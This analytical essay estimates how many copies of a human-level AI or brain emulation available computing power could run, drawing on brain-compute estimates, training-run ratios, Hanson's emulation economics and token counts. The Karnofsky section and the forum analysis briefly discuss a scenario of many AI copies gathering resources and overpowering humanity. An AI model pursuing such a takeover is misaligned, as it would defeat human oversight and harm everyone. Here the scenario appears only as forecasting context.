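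A defender of the brain method can also reply that Epoch's workers do only what current AIs can do, while Carlsmith's figure is meant to be enough for any mental task a person can do. An AI that could do all of those tasks might need far more computation per hour of work than GPT-5 does. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. If so, an AI might need about as much computation as a brain to do those tasks, even if it could do easier work with much less.

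This is a good reason to use a brain figure for a future AI that could replace people entirely, but it doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is the right one. Evolution and AI training are different processes, and the first such AI could be less efficient than the brain. If it needed 10^16 FLOP/s, the 15 million H100-equivalents could run 1.5 million copies at full utilization and 75,000 at 5%. It could also be more efficient than the brain, because it wouldn't have to control a body or do its arithmetic with neurons. Most jobs don't use everything a brain can do, so even an AI that could do any job might need the full amount only for the hardest parts.

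## Running copies on the computing power that trained the model

Comparisons with the brain give a rough estimate of the computation a future AI would need. Another method starts from the computation used to train a model. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and the developer still has the chips when training ends, so it can use them to run many copies at once. Dividing the training computation by the computation one copy needs per second gives the total running time, across all copies, that the same chips could provide in a period as long as the training.

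In 2022, Holden Karnofsky used this method in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* to argue that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity through their numbers. He imagines that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training takes 10^30 FLOP and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

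The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the roughly 5 billion people of working age. Because the copies would run day and night, they would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion people working 2,000 hours a year. He treats the 300 million as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could look for ways to run on less computation.

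### Where the two inputs come from

Karnofsky took both inputs from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra forecasts when developers could train AI that transforms the world, and treats computation as the main bottleneck. She estimates the computing power needed to run the model from that of the brain, using Carlsmith's work. Karnofsky says his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s is about a tenth of her central value but well within its margin of error.

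Three of Cotra's methods for estimating training computation extrapolate from existing neural networks. They multiply the model's computation per "subjective second" by the number of subjective seconds needed to train it. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of reading. The three methods differ in horizon length, which is how long the model must work before its performance can be judged. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives the totals as about 10^32 FLOP for short horizons, 10^34 for medium and 10^37 for long.

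Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP is at about the 30th percentile of the short-horizon estimate and is about ten times the computation available in 2036 under Cotra's central forecast. He chose these values to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly soon.

Dividing Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a model by her estimate of the computation per second needed to run it gives the model's subjective years of experience in training. Karnofsky's 300 million years is therefore also the amount of experience his model had in training. This is why a harder training problem leads to a larger population. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the short-horizon training total would run the model for about 3 billion years and the long-horizon total for about 300 trillion. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central values would strengthen his case.

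The training runs whose computing power could run the most copies are also the hardest to carry out. At their full rated speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take about a year and a half to perform 10^30 FLOP and about 16 million years to perform 10^37.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His median estimate is that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates, quotes his calculation that this much computation could run about 3 trillion AIs for a year at 10^16 FLOP/s each, or several hundred for every person alive.

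Davidson doesn't expect a developer to end up in that position. He gives the number as a reason to think human-level AI would come earlier, because a developer with that much computation could train a weaker model and make up for its weakness by running it much more. Better algorithms would also reduce the 10^36. If they cut the computation needed for training by a factor of a thousand but didn't change the computation needed to run the model, the same calculation would give 3 billion AIs instead of 3 trillion.

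Cotra and Piper claim in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. For a laboratory with a thousand employees, that would be 100 million AI workers, which is closer to Karnofsky's figure than to Davidson's.

### The ratio for a language model

For a language model, the ratio follows from the way training works. To produce one token, the model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In training, it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4 FLOP. Therefore:

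- training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens
- running takes about 2 × parameters for each token

Dividing the computation used to train a model by the computation needed to process one token cancels the parameters and leaves three times the number of training tokens. A developer that trained a model on a trillion tokens could use the same amount of computation to process three trillion more. The model's size doesn't affect this result, because a larger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

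Jacob Steinhardt's calculation for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is consistent with this. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which implies about 300 billion training tokens. Running it takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the computation used for training is enough to run it for about 9 × 10^11 tokens, three times the number in its training data. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's estimate of the speed of human thought, that is about 3,400 years of continuous thinking.

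The number of copies depends on how developers use additional training computation. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, the best use is to increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred times more computation means ten times more parameters and ten times more data, so the number of copies grows with the square root of the training computation.

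Davidson used this rule to estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it at 10 tokens a second each. He put training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and running the model at 10^12 FLOP per token. The table shows how the number of copies could change if a later model took 10,000 times as much computation to train over the same number of days.

| Use of the extra computation | Growth in training data | Copies on the training chips |
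|---|---|---|
| A larger model with the same data | none | 300,000 |
| More parameters and more data, equally | 100-fold | 30 million |
| More data at the same running cost | 10,000-fold | 3 billion |

*Counting AGIs* tries the first and last assumptions, and calls the fixed-ratio method its least appealing. The middle row is a reasonable default, but developers have a reason to move toward the last row, because a model with fewer parameters and more training data costs less to serve to customers.

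### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt extended his GPT-3 calculation to a model trained in 2030 with 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3 used. Under the square-root rule, his GPT-3 figure grows about 180-fold, to 620,000 years. GPT-3 also had about four times as many parameters as was ideal for its training computation, and correcting for this raises the figure to 2.5 million years.

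He then considered what would happen if developers ran short of text. The ratio might grow only eightfold from GPT-3, instead of 180-fold, if good text were a strict limit, but it might grow 300-fold if models generated more training data for themselves. His central guess is about 100-fold. His final forecast is 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a 50% chance that the true number is between 400,000 and 10 million. The factors he states multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range.

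Steinhardt guesses that his forecast is lower than Cotra's and Davidson's mainly because he allows for the shortage of text. That allowance lowers his estimate by less than half, so it can't explain most of the gap between his 1.8 million years and Karnofsky's 300 million. Karnofsky's training run is a hundred times larger, which accounts for a factor of ten under the square-root rule. Steinhardt says he would expect about 18 million years from a run of that size, and Karnofsky's number is still about 17 times higher.

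The rest of the gap comes from how little computing power Karnofsky's model needs to run. A language model trained with 10^30 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 90 trillion parameters. Running it at the speed of human thought would take about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 15 times Karnofsky's 10^14. To match both of his inputs, a developer would have to train a model of about 6 trillion parameters on 28 quadrillion tokens, roughly 90,000 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. There isn't that much existing text, so the model would have to learn mostly from something else, such as practice on simulated tasks. Steinhardt's 18 million is a better estimate for a 10^30 FLOP model trained the way models were in the early 2020s.

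### From years of work to copies at once

The ratio gives an amount of work, but the number of copies running at once also depends on how long the training took. If Karnofsky's developer performed 10^30 FLOP in a year, its chips could run about 300 million copies. Training in 100 days would take more chips, enough to run about 1.2 billion copies, while training over three years would take only enough to run about 100 million. *Counting AGIs* assumes 100 days because leading developers had kept their runs under 180 days to avoid finishing with outdated hardware and methods. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in about 35 days, so the 3,400 years of thinking correspond to about 36,000 copies running at once.

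These numbers assume that the chips do as much useful work per second when running the model as they did when training it. They usually do less, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory when the model generates one token at a time. If utilization were 40% in training and 10% in inference, the number of copies would fall to a quarter of the estimate.

The developer may also have rented its chips. A reader of Karnofsky's essay asked what would happen if a company spent 99% of its budget on training and had 1% left to run the model. One answer was that investors who had paid for a speculative training run would pay at least as much again once it succeeded. That is plausible for a system that can do people's jobs, though finding enough free chips could take months.

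More often, estimating from a training run gives too few copies, because a single run uses only part of a developer's chips. *Counting AGIs* projected that the largest run of 2025 would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s over 100 days. If the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, those chips could run about 1.2 million copies at the speed of human thought. At 20% utilization, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could supply about 12 times as much useful computation, enough for about 15 million copies. When a company's fleet is known, it is better to divide the fleet's computing power by the amount each copy needs than to infer the number of chips from a training run.

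### Doubts about the size of Karnofsky's training run

An analysis on an online forum disputes Karnofsky's estimate of "several hundred million" copies, though its author claims no special expertise and says the view is weakly held. According to the analysis, 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output, and prices halve every 2.5 to 4 years. At that rate, the cost would fall to between $160 billion and $740 billion by 2036. Even the low end is more than Cotra expected anyone to spend. She assumed that the most a developer would pay for one run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040.

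Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that chip production could support a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Karnofsky's 10^30 is therefore a reasonable guess for the 2030s. But the central estimate requires about 100 million H100-equivalents for training, five times the number sold by the end of 2025, so his 300 million copies would run on chips that nobody has made yet.

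The author's second objection in the forum analysis is that nobody could put so many workers to use quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would need job descriptions and a hierarchy for them, and inventions would still have to go through manufacturing, trials and regulators. The author suggests that competitors would catch up within six months to two years, which leaves little time for any of this. These are good reasons to expect a slower economic effect, but they don't reduce the number of copies the chips could run. The author also thinks that Karnofsky's conclusion about a takeover is plausible with far fewer copies.

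### Newer ways of training

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The computing power used to train them is still enough to run them for three times as many tokens as the training data contained, because the number of active parameters cancels in the same way. Mistakenly counting all the parameters can greatly understate the number of copies. *Counting AGIs* calculates that GPT-4's training chips could run about 52,000 copies if every token used all of its reported 1.76 trillion parameters, and about 518,000 if each token used a tenth of them.

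Synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training, raises the ratio. Steinhardt considers a method in which the model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and learns from about five of them. Writing the discarded chains also takes computation, so each token the model learns from takes 2.8 times as much computation as usual. A developer with a fixed budget would respond by training a somewhat smaller model, and Steinhardt estimates that its training computation would then be enough to generate about 1.7 times as many tokens.

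Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, can have a similar effect. A model that works for hours before it gets a score uses a lot of computation to learn a little. This is Cotra's long-horizon case, in which training takes much more computation but running the model does not. But a model trained on long attempts may also need long attempts to do its work.

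The method assumes that a model stops changing when training ends, as present models mostly do. If each copy had to keep adjusting its parameters on the job, processing a token would take about 6 FLOP per parameter instead of 2, and the chips could run a third as many copies. Copies that learned different things would also need separate storage for what they had learned.

### Models that reason at length

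The most serious problem for the large estimates is that a token of AI output may do less than a token of human thought. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they write more. *Counting AGIs* considers cases in which an AI needs 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. If it needed 100 times as many, Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million years of work would fall to 18,000 years.

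Karnofsky assumes that a copy running at 10^14 FLOP/s works as fast as a person, so he doesn't need to count tokens. If a copy had to do 100 times as much reasoning to keep up with a person, it would need 10^16 FLOP/s, and his estimate would fall from 300 million copies to 3 million.

A commenter on another forum raised this objection after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. In its high setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task. The commenter argued that Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if the first human-level AI were that expensive. At that price, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training could spend another $1 billion and complete only about 330,000 tasks. If each task would take a person an hour, the total would be a year's work for about 170 people.

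Another commenter replied that running a huge number of copies in parallel is itself a way of using more computation to solve a problem. On this view, the same chips could run either a very large group of ordinary workers or a few slow geniuses, with what might be similar total intellectual power. The reply works if the long reasoning produces something that ordinary workers could not, but not if an AI needs $3,000 of computation to do what one ordinary person does in an hour. In that case, the developer would have neither a very large group of workers nor any geniuses.

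The cost of the hardest tasks also overstates the average cost. *Counting AGIs* argues that a well-designed system would answer easy questions immediately and reason at length only when it had to. Most jobs include plenty of easy work. The price of o3 is a poor guide to the cost of later systems, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

But the first human-level AI may well need a lot of computing power to run by the standards of its time. Developers can improve results either by training a better model or by letting an existing one reason for longer, so the first model to reach human level will probably need a great deal of reasoning to do so. Davidson expected this trade-off to bring human-level AI forward. It also makes the first population of AI workers smaller, because the training run is smaller and each worker needs more computing power.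 Even with Karnofsky's full 10^30 FLOP, only about 300,000 copies could work for a year if each needed 1,000 times the computing power he assumed.

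## Population size in the economics of brain emulations

Comparing chips with brains or training runs gives the number of copies the chips could run. Whether anyone would pay to run them is a separate question, which the economist Robin Hanson has worked on since the 1990s. He studies emulations, the computer models of particular brains whose computing needs Sandberg and Bostrom estimated. In his account, the number of emulations depends on what their work is worth and what their hardware costs. People will also build more chips if emulations can earn enough to pay for them.

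### Why copying continues

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that scientists learn to copy a brain into a computer before they learn to write software as capable as a person. The emulation and every further copy could do the original person's job. The number of emulations could therefore grow as fast as factories could make the hardware to run them, if someone paid for it.

Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is offered funding for a copy of herself. The copy would start without her possessions or her job. She accepts if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She will therefore keep making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to her minimum.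 Even if most emulations refused to do this, a few willing ones could supply the whole profession, and wages would still fall unless those few agreed to keep them up.

Few people today would work for bare subsistence, so wages would stop falling well above that level if preferences stayed the same. Hanson expects preferences to change, because the emulations willing to work for the lowest wages would make the most copies, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. He doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, since they would keep any comforts that raised their productivity enough to cover the cost.

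In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He told Gizmodo that the wage in each trade would have three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. The training share could be tiny, since a $1 million course spread over a million copies adds $1 to the cost of each.

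### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that employers in one trade hire a million people at $80,000 a year, and an emulation that does the job equally well at human speed costs $10,000 a year to run. The first copy earns $70,000 a year more than it costs, so lenders are willing to finance more. As copies multiply, employers put them to less valuable uses and the wage falls.

If halving the wage doubles the number of workers employers want, then employers who want 2 million at $40,000 will want 4 million at $20,000 and 8 million at $10,000. If a copy costs $10,000 to run, copying stops at 8 million workers, because another copy would earn less than that. By then, human workers unwilling to work for $10,000 have left the trade. If the running cost halves to $5,000, copying resumes and continues until there are 16 million workers.

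The result depends heavily on how strongly demand responds to the wage:

| Workers wanted when the wage halves | Emulations at $10,000 a year | Emulations at $5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as many | 2.8 million | 4 million |
| 2 times as many | 8 million | 16 million |
| 4 times as many | 64 million | 256 million |

The stock of chips still limits the number of emulations in the short run. If demand follows the middle row and existing chips can run only 2 million emulations, each one's work is worth $40,000 a year. Chip owners can charge up to that much for hardware that costs $10,000 a year to provide, which gives them a strong reason to build more. If the chips could run 20 million emulations, capacity for 12 million would sit idle or go to other uses.

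Hanson's factor of four also makes a large difference. If wages settled at four times the running cost, the middle row would give 2 million emulations instead of 8 million.

### What speed costs

The emulations in the example think at human speed, but Hanson expects most to run about 1,000 times faster. In *The Age of Em*, he treats running cost as roughly proportional to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. So one emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as 1,000 at human speed. The 8 million workers in the example could instead be 8,000 fast ones, with the same running cost and total hours of thought.

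*Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Hanson's blog, bases this on the brain's design. A brain has a great many slow cells working at once, so engineers can speed up an emulation by dividing the cells among more circuits. An emulation that thinks twice as fast needs twice as much computation per second, and so about twice the hardware.

This works until the circuits are too slow. According to *Scales*, a chapter of the book, neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If computing whether a neuron fires took 10,000 circuit cycles, an emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain. Expensive energy or cooling would lower that limit. At the slow end, AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory, so slowing down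 saves little once memory is the main cost.

The assumption that an emulation's cost is proportional to its speed may not hold for other kinds of AI. AI 2027 forecasts that, for language models, the cost of a copy rises much faster than its speed.

If an hour of thought costs the same at any speed, how fast emulations run depends on other factors. *Fast Em Bosses* lists several. Emulations that control machinery need to match its pace, and those that often talk to each other need similar speeds. Managers, negotiators and teams in a race gain from being faster. But at 1,000 times human speed, emulations can talk naturally only within about 15 kilometers of each other, because light takes 100 microseconds to cover that distance and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second.

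Running emulations slowly is a problem if the economy changes quickly. Hanson assumes that an emulation economy would double every month. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career takes 18 days. At ten times human speed it takes five years, and the job would probably disappear long before the career ended. *Variations*, another chapter, puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed and suggests that it may slowly decline as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them.

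### Hanson's population figures

In 1994, Hanson wrote that billions of emulations could live and work in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. He assumed that running a brain at human speed takes 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build computers from molecule-sized mechanical parts. A body 7 millimeters tall could then hold a brain that used 16 watts and ran about 260 times faster than a person's.

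A billion such emulations would use 16 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI chips in January 2026, and would do as much thinking as 260 billion people. This would require far more efficient hardware than today's. Each emulation would use 16 watts to run at 260 times human speed, or about 0.06 watts per human-speed mind. An H100, which could run about one human-speed mind at its full rated speed, needs 1,450 watts.

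*Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), a short paper by Hanson, extrapolates a larger figure from history. According to the paper, the typical community size in each era was roughly the square of that in the era before. Farmers lived in villages of about a thousand people, and most people now live in metropolitan areas of around a million. If the pattern continued, emulations would live in communities of about a trillion. This is weak evidence because the pattern has only two earlier steps. The range is also wide, since the paper gives today's metropolitan areas as 100,000 to 10 million people, and squaring those numbers gives 10 billion to 100 trillion.

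A trillion emulations at 1,000 times human speed would need 10^30 operations a second, even at the 10^15 per mind that Hanson assumed in 1994. That is about 50 million times the rated 16-bit performance of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that do one task, often lasting an hour of their own time, and then end or retire. He estimates that these copies cut the cost of labor by a factor of two or three because they need little rest or leisure.

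### Whether demand would keep up

The most direct way for Hanson to be wrong about these numbers is for useful work to run out. His answer is in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses a standard model of economic growth:

output = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

L is labor by people and by machines that can replace them, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, such as factories, and A is the general level of technology. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Doubling labor alone would cut the wage by about 40%, but the extra output pays for more factories and computers, which make labor more valuable again. His blog post *Em Scale Economies* gives this as the reason an emulation economy would grow faster than ours, where the supply of labor can't keep up with capital.

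With these values, each halving of computer prices eventually raises output 2.3-fold and the number of machine workers 4.5-fold. Hanson assumes computer prices halve every two years and general technology improves by 1% a year. Output then doubles every 18 months and the machine population about every ten months, while wages fall as fast as computer prices.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), doubts that anything like this could happen. Responding to the book's still faster rate of one doubling a month, he argues that zoning, other regulation, and shortages of natural resources and suitable locations would slow growth. He adds that if emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. He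 says obstacles may have delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that did so first could quickly dominate the world.

Caplan's objection is stronger against monthly doubling than against a large population. Even if bottlenecks completely stopped the growth of factories and other capital, each halving of computer prices in Hanson's model would still raise the number of machine workers 2.6-fold. After ten halvings, the population would be about 13,000 times larger, compared with 3.5 million times if capital could grow freely. But the model assumes that employers can always find some use for more workers with the same equipment. If they couldn't, the top row of the table would be closer to the truth, or even too high.

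Martin Ford, a writer on automation, raises a different problem in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009). If wages collapse, consumers may be unable to buy what the machines make. Hanson answers that people could live on income from capital, which would grow with the economy. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what emulations would produce, Hanson replied on Econlib that they would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication.

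### Limits on copying

Emulations might also agree to make fewer copies. In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson (2000), Hal Finney pointed out that each new copy lowers the wages of the others, so even those who copy themselves most may not like the outcome. A family of copies that controlled a whole trade could limit its numbers to keep wages up. If demand followed the bottom row of the table, the family would profit most at a wage of $20,000, twice the running cost, and would stop at 16 million copies instead of 64 million. This limit would last only while the family had no serious competitor, because a rival family could undercut it.

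Governments could ban or ration copying. In 1994, Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until some country allowed them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he adds that cheap emulations would be so profitable that anything short of draconian worldwide enforcement would lead to a huge black market. A black market would threaten a ban less than a country that openly permitted copying, because 2 million emulations would draw about 3 gigawatts if each needed one H100-equivalent, and that much power use is hard to hide.

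Hanson would rather governments tax copies and compensate the people who lose out. In the middle row of the table, a tax of $10,000 a year on each copy would double the cost of a copy and cut the population from 8 million to 4 million. Laws can therefore change the population a great deal without stopping copying.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether emulations would be slaves. *Caplan Debate Status* reports Caplan's view that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, and that people would at first control which brains to copy. Hanson sees no good reason to expect that all emulations would be slaves. The answer matters much less for the number of emulations than for the emulations themselves. An owner profits from another copy as long as its work is worth more than it costs to run, and under the same condition a free emulation could repay a loan for its hardware. Ownership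 might raise the number, because an owner could ignore an emulation's wish not to be copied.

### Feasibility and the running cost

Emulation may never be possible, or other kinds of AI may make it unnecessary. Hanson told Scientific American that emulation requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and models of every kind of brain cell. None was good enough yet, but he thought all three probably would be within about a century. Caplan considers the scenario astronomically unlikely. *The Age of Em* assumes that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. Progress in language models since 2016 has made that order of events much less likely.

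The wage argument also applies to other AI that can do a person's work and that people can copy for the price of the hardware. Hanson's growth model covers machine intelligence of every kind, and *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for AI that can do all economically valuable work. In Restrepo's model, as computing power grows, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, meaning what those resources could earn in another use.

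The argument cannot determine the running cost. In another exchange, Hanson (2000) proposed as a premise that emulations would become cheaper than human workers while human labor was still highly valued. Robert Bradbury replied that the question was when this would happen.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's rented computing in 2025 imply a cost of about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At full utilization, an AI that needed Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would therefore cost about $10,000 a year to run, and an emulation that modeled the brain's spikes, at 10^18 FLOP/s, would cost about $10 million. The world's AI chips could run about 15,000 of these emulations, but no employer would pay $10 million a year for one to do an $80,000 job. Computing would have to become 125 times cheaper before the first emulation broke even, and 1,000 times cheaper before the trade in the example employed 8 million.

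## Converting tokens into hours of human thought

Present-day models offer another way to estimate how much computing power a worker needs. Analysts can estimate how many tokens a company's models produce in a day. If a person's working day also comes to some number of tokens, dividing one by the other gives a number of workers:

workers = tokens the AI produces per day ÷ tokens one person processes per day

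Epoch AI used this method in October 2025 to estimate that OpenAI had the hardware for 7 million digital workers. It's hard to say how many tokens a person processes, or whether a person's token is worth the same as a model's.

### OpenAI's tokens per day

Epoch used reports in The Information, a technology news site, to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, to run its models. Epoch's figure of 10^25 FLOP a day is based on those 480,000 and assumes 4-bit arithmetic on the newer chips that support it and 8-bit on the others.

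Epoch estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, assuming 50 to 300 billion active parameters. The chips could therefore produce about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch reports as 10 to 100 trillion.

Epoch also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would have handled 4 billion a day by September. Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. It added a quarter as many for the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, for a total of 20 trillion. The assumed average is the weakest part of this estimate. 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, which is longer than most chat replies, so the figure presumably includes hidden reasoning or text that the model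 reads. An average of 1,000 tokens would cut the total to 5 trillion.

The chip-based method estimates how many tokens OpenAI could produce, while the message-based method estimates how many its customers requested. The message-based estimate falls near the bottom of the chip-based range, so either GPT-5 is toward the large end of Epoch's guess about its size or some chip capacity was unused. Epoch combined the two estimates, with their uncertainties, into a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's inference fleet had grown to about 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would raise the total to about 34 trillion tokens a day on the same assumptions.

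### Two ways to turn tokens into workers

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. Calculating by the second gives the same result. OpenAI's total is about 220 million tokens a second, enough for 26 million streams of thought at 8.4 tokens a second. Each stream runs around the clock, so it matches three people working eight-hour days.

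Epoch didn't want to rely on this number, because it assumes that a GPT-5 token does as much as a token of human thought. Epoch's other conversion uses software tasks that METR timed people doing. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two conversions gives Epoch's median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. At the median, each worker-day takes about 2.7 million tokens, so Epoch in effect treats 11 GPT-5 tokens as one token of human thought. The median is close to the software range's logarithmic midpoint of about 7.6 million. The thinking rate therefore has little effect on the central estimate, although it helps to explain why the upper end of the interval is so high.

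### Where the 380 words a minute come from

Forecasters who use 380 words a minute usually trace it to a psychology experiment in *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990). Participants silently solved short verbal problems while electrodes recorded faint activity in their speech muscles. They then reported the words that had gone through their minds, often fragments, which Korba counted as "elliptical" inner speech. Afterward, they expanded the fragments into a full statement of how they had solved the problem, and Korba counted those words as "extended" inner speech.

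The rate usually quoted for the fragments is 380 words a minute. The full statements were equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone can speak. *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language* (Lœvenbruck, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2018) takes this as evidence that inner speech leaves out words and grammar that speech aloud would need.

Korba didn't measure how much people think in a working day. The problems were short and verbal, and the counts depended on people's own reports. Participants may also have included steps in the full statement that they worked out only while explaining themselves. Muscle activity rose with the number of elliptical words, which gives the reports some support. However, the relationship was stronger when people solved simple problems quickly, and most professional work isn't like that.

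Inner speech in full sentences appears to be slower. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to time themselves making up sentences silently and aloud. The silent sentences were only slightly faster than the spoken ones. A blog post, *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, converts a measurement of this kind into about 260 words a minute. At that rate, an eight-hour day of thought is 166,000 tokens, and OpenAI's count rises to 114 million workers.

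A forecaster could also make a case for using the figure of 4,000 words a minute. A reasoning model often spells out steps that a person would skip, so its text may be more like Korba's full statements than the fragments. At that rate, an eight-hour day is about 2.6 million tokens and the 80 million workers become about 7 million, which matches Epoch's median only by coincidence. One small experiment can therefore support an estimate of either 80 million workers or 7 million, depending on which of its two counts a forecaster uses.

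### Other counts of a person's daily tokens

The easiest alternative to observe is what people say and write. Thompson (2026), in a tally of AI companies' output, counts about 16,000 words per person per day, 13,000 of them spoken. The spoken figure comes from research that recorded snippets of 2,197 people's daily lives. Since 16,000 words are about 21,000 tokens, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of about 890 million people. This is a reasonable way to compare how much text people and machines produce, but a poor way to count workers, because it leaves out human thinking while including the model's reasoning. It also covers a person's whole day, including conversation outside work.

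AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that human thought is faster than Epoch does. It equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, implying that a person thinks at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. That lowers the count to 49 million workers. Elsewhere the forecast equates 230 tokens a second with about 20 times human speed, which implies a little over 500 words a minute and about 57 million workers, a difference due only to rounding.

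The blog post estimates that a language-heavy office worker reads, hears, says and thinks a total of about 381,000 tokens per waking day. Reading and media account for 197,000, conversation for 51,000 and inner speech for 133,000. The author calls the total a reasonable upper bound. The table divides OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by each figure.

| What counts as a person's day | Tokens per person | Workers |
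|---|---|---|
| Words spoken and written, whole day (Thompson) | 21,000 | 890 million |
| Full-sentence inner speech, 260 words a minute for eight hours | 166,000 | 114 million |
| Inner speech, 380 words a minute for eight hours (Epoch) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Everything read, heard, said and thought in words, whole day (*How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*) | 381,000 | 50 million |
| Thought at 10 words a second for eight hours (AI 2027) | 384,000 | 49 million |
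| Full statements, 4,000 words a minute for eight hours (Korba) | 2.6 million | 7 million |

The middle four rows are within about a factor of two of each other, which makes 240,000 look more reliable than it is, because all four count words and treat a word in a person's head as equal to a word from a model.

### Thinking without words

Multiplying a thinking rate by eight hours assumes that people talk to themselves the whole time. Some scholars believe they do. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky as saying, "You can't go a minute without talking to yourself."

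Psychologists find much less inner speech when they sample people's thoughts at random moments. In a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling, people carry a beeper, note what was in their mind just before it sounded, and later describe it in an interview. According to the blog post, inner speech turns up in about 20% to 23% of sampled moments. At other times, people report images, feelings or what Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, call unsymbolized thinking. These reports aren't fully reliable either. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, note that the reports sometimes seem to contradict questionnaire results, and that the long interviews may change what people report.

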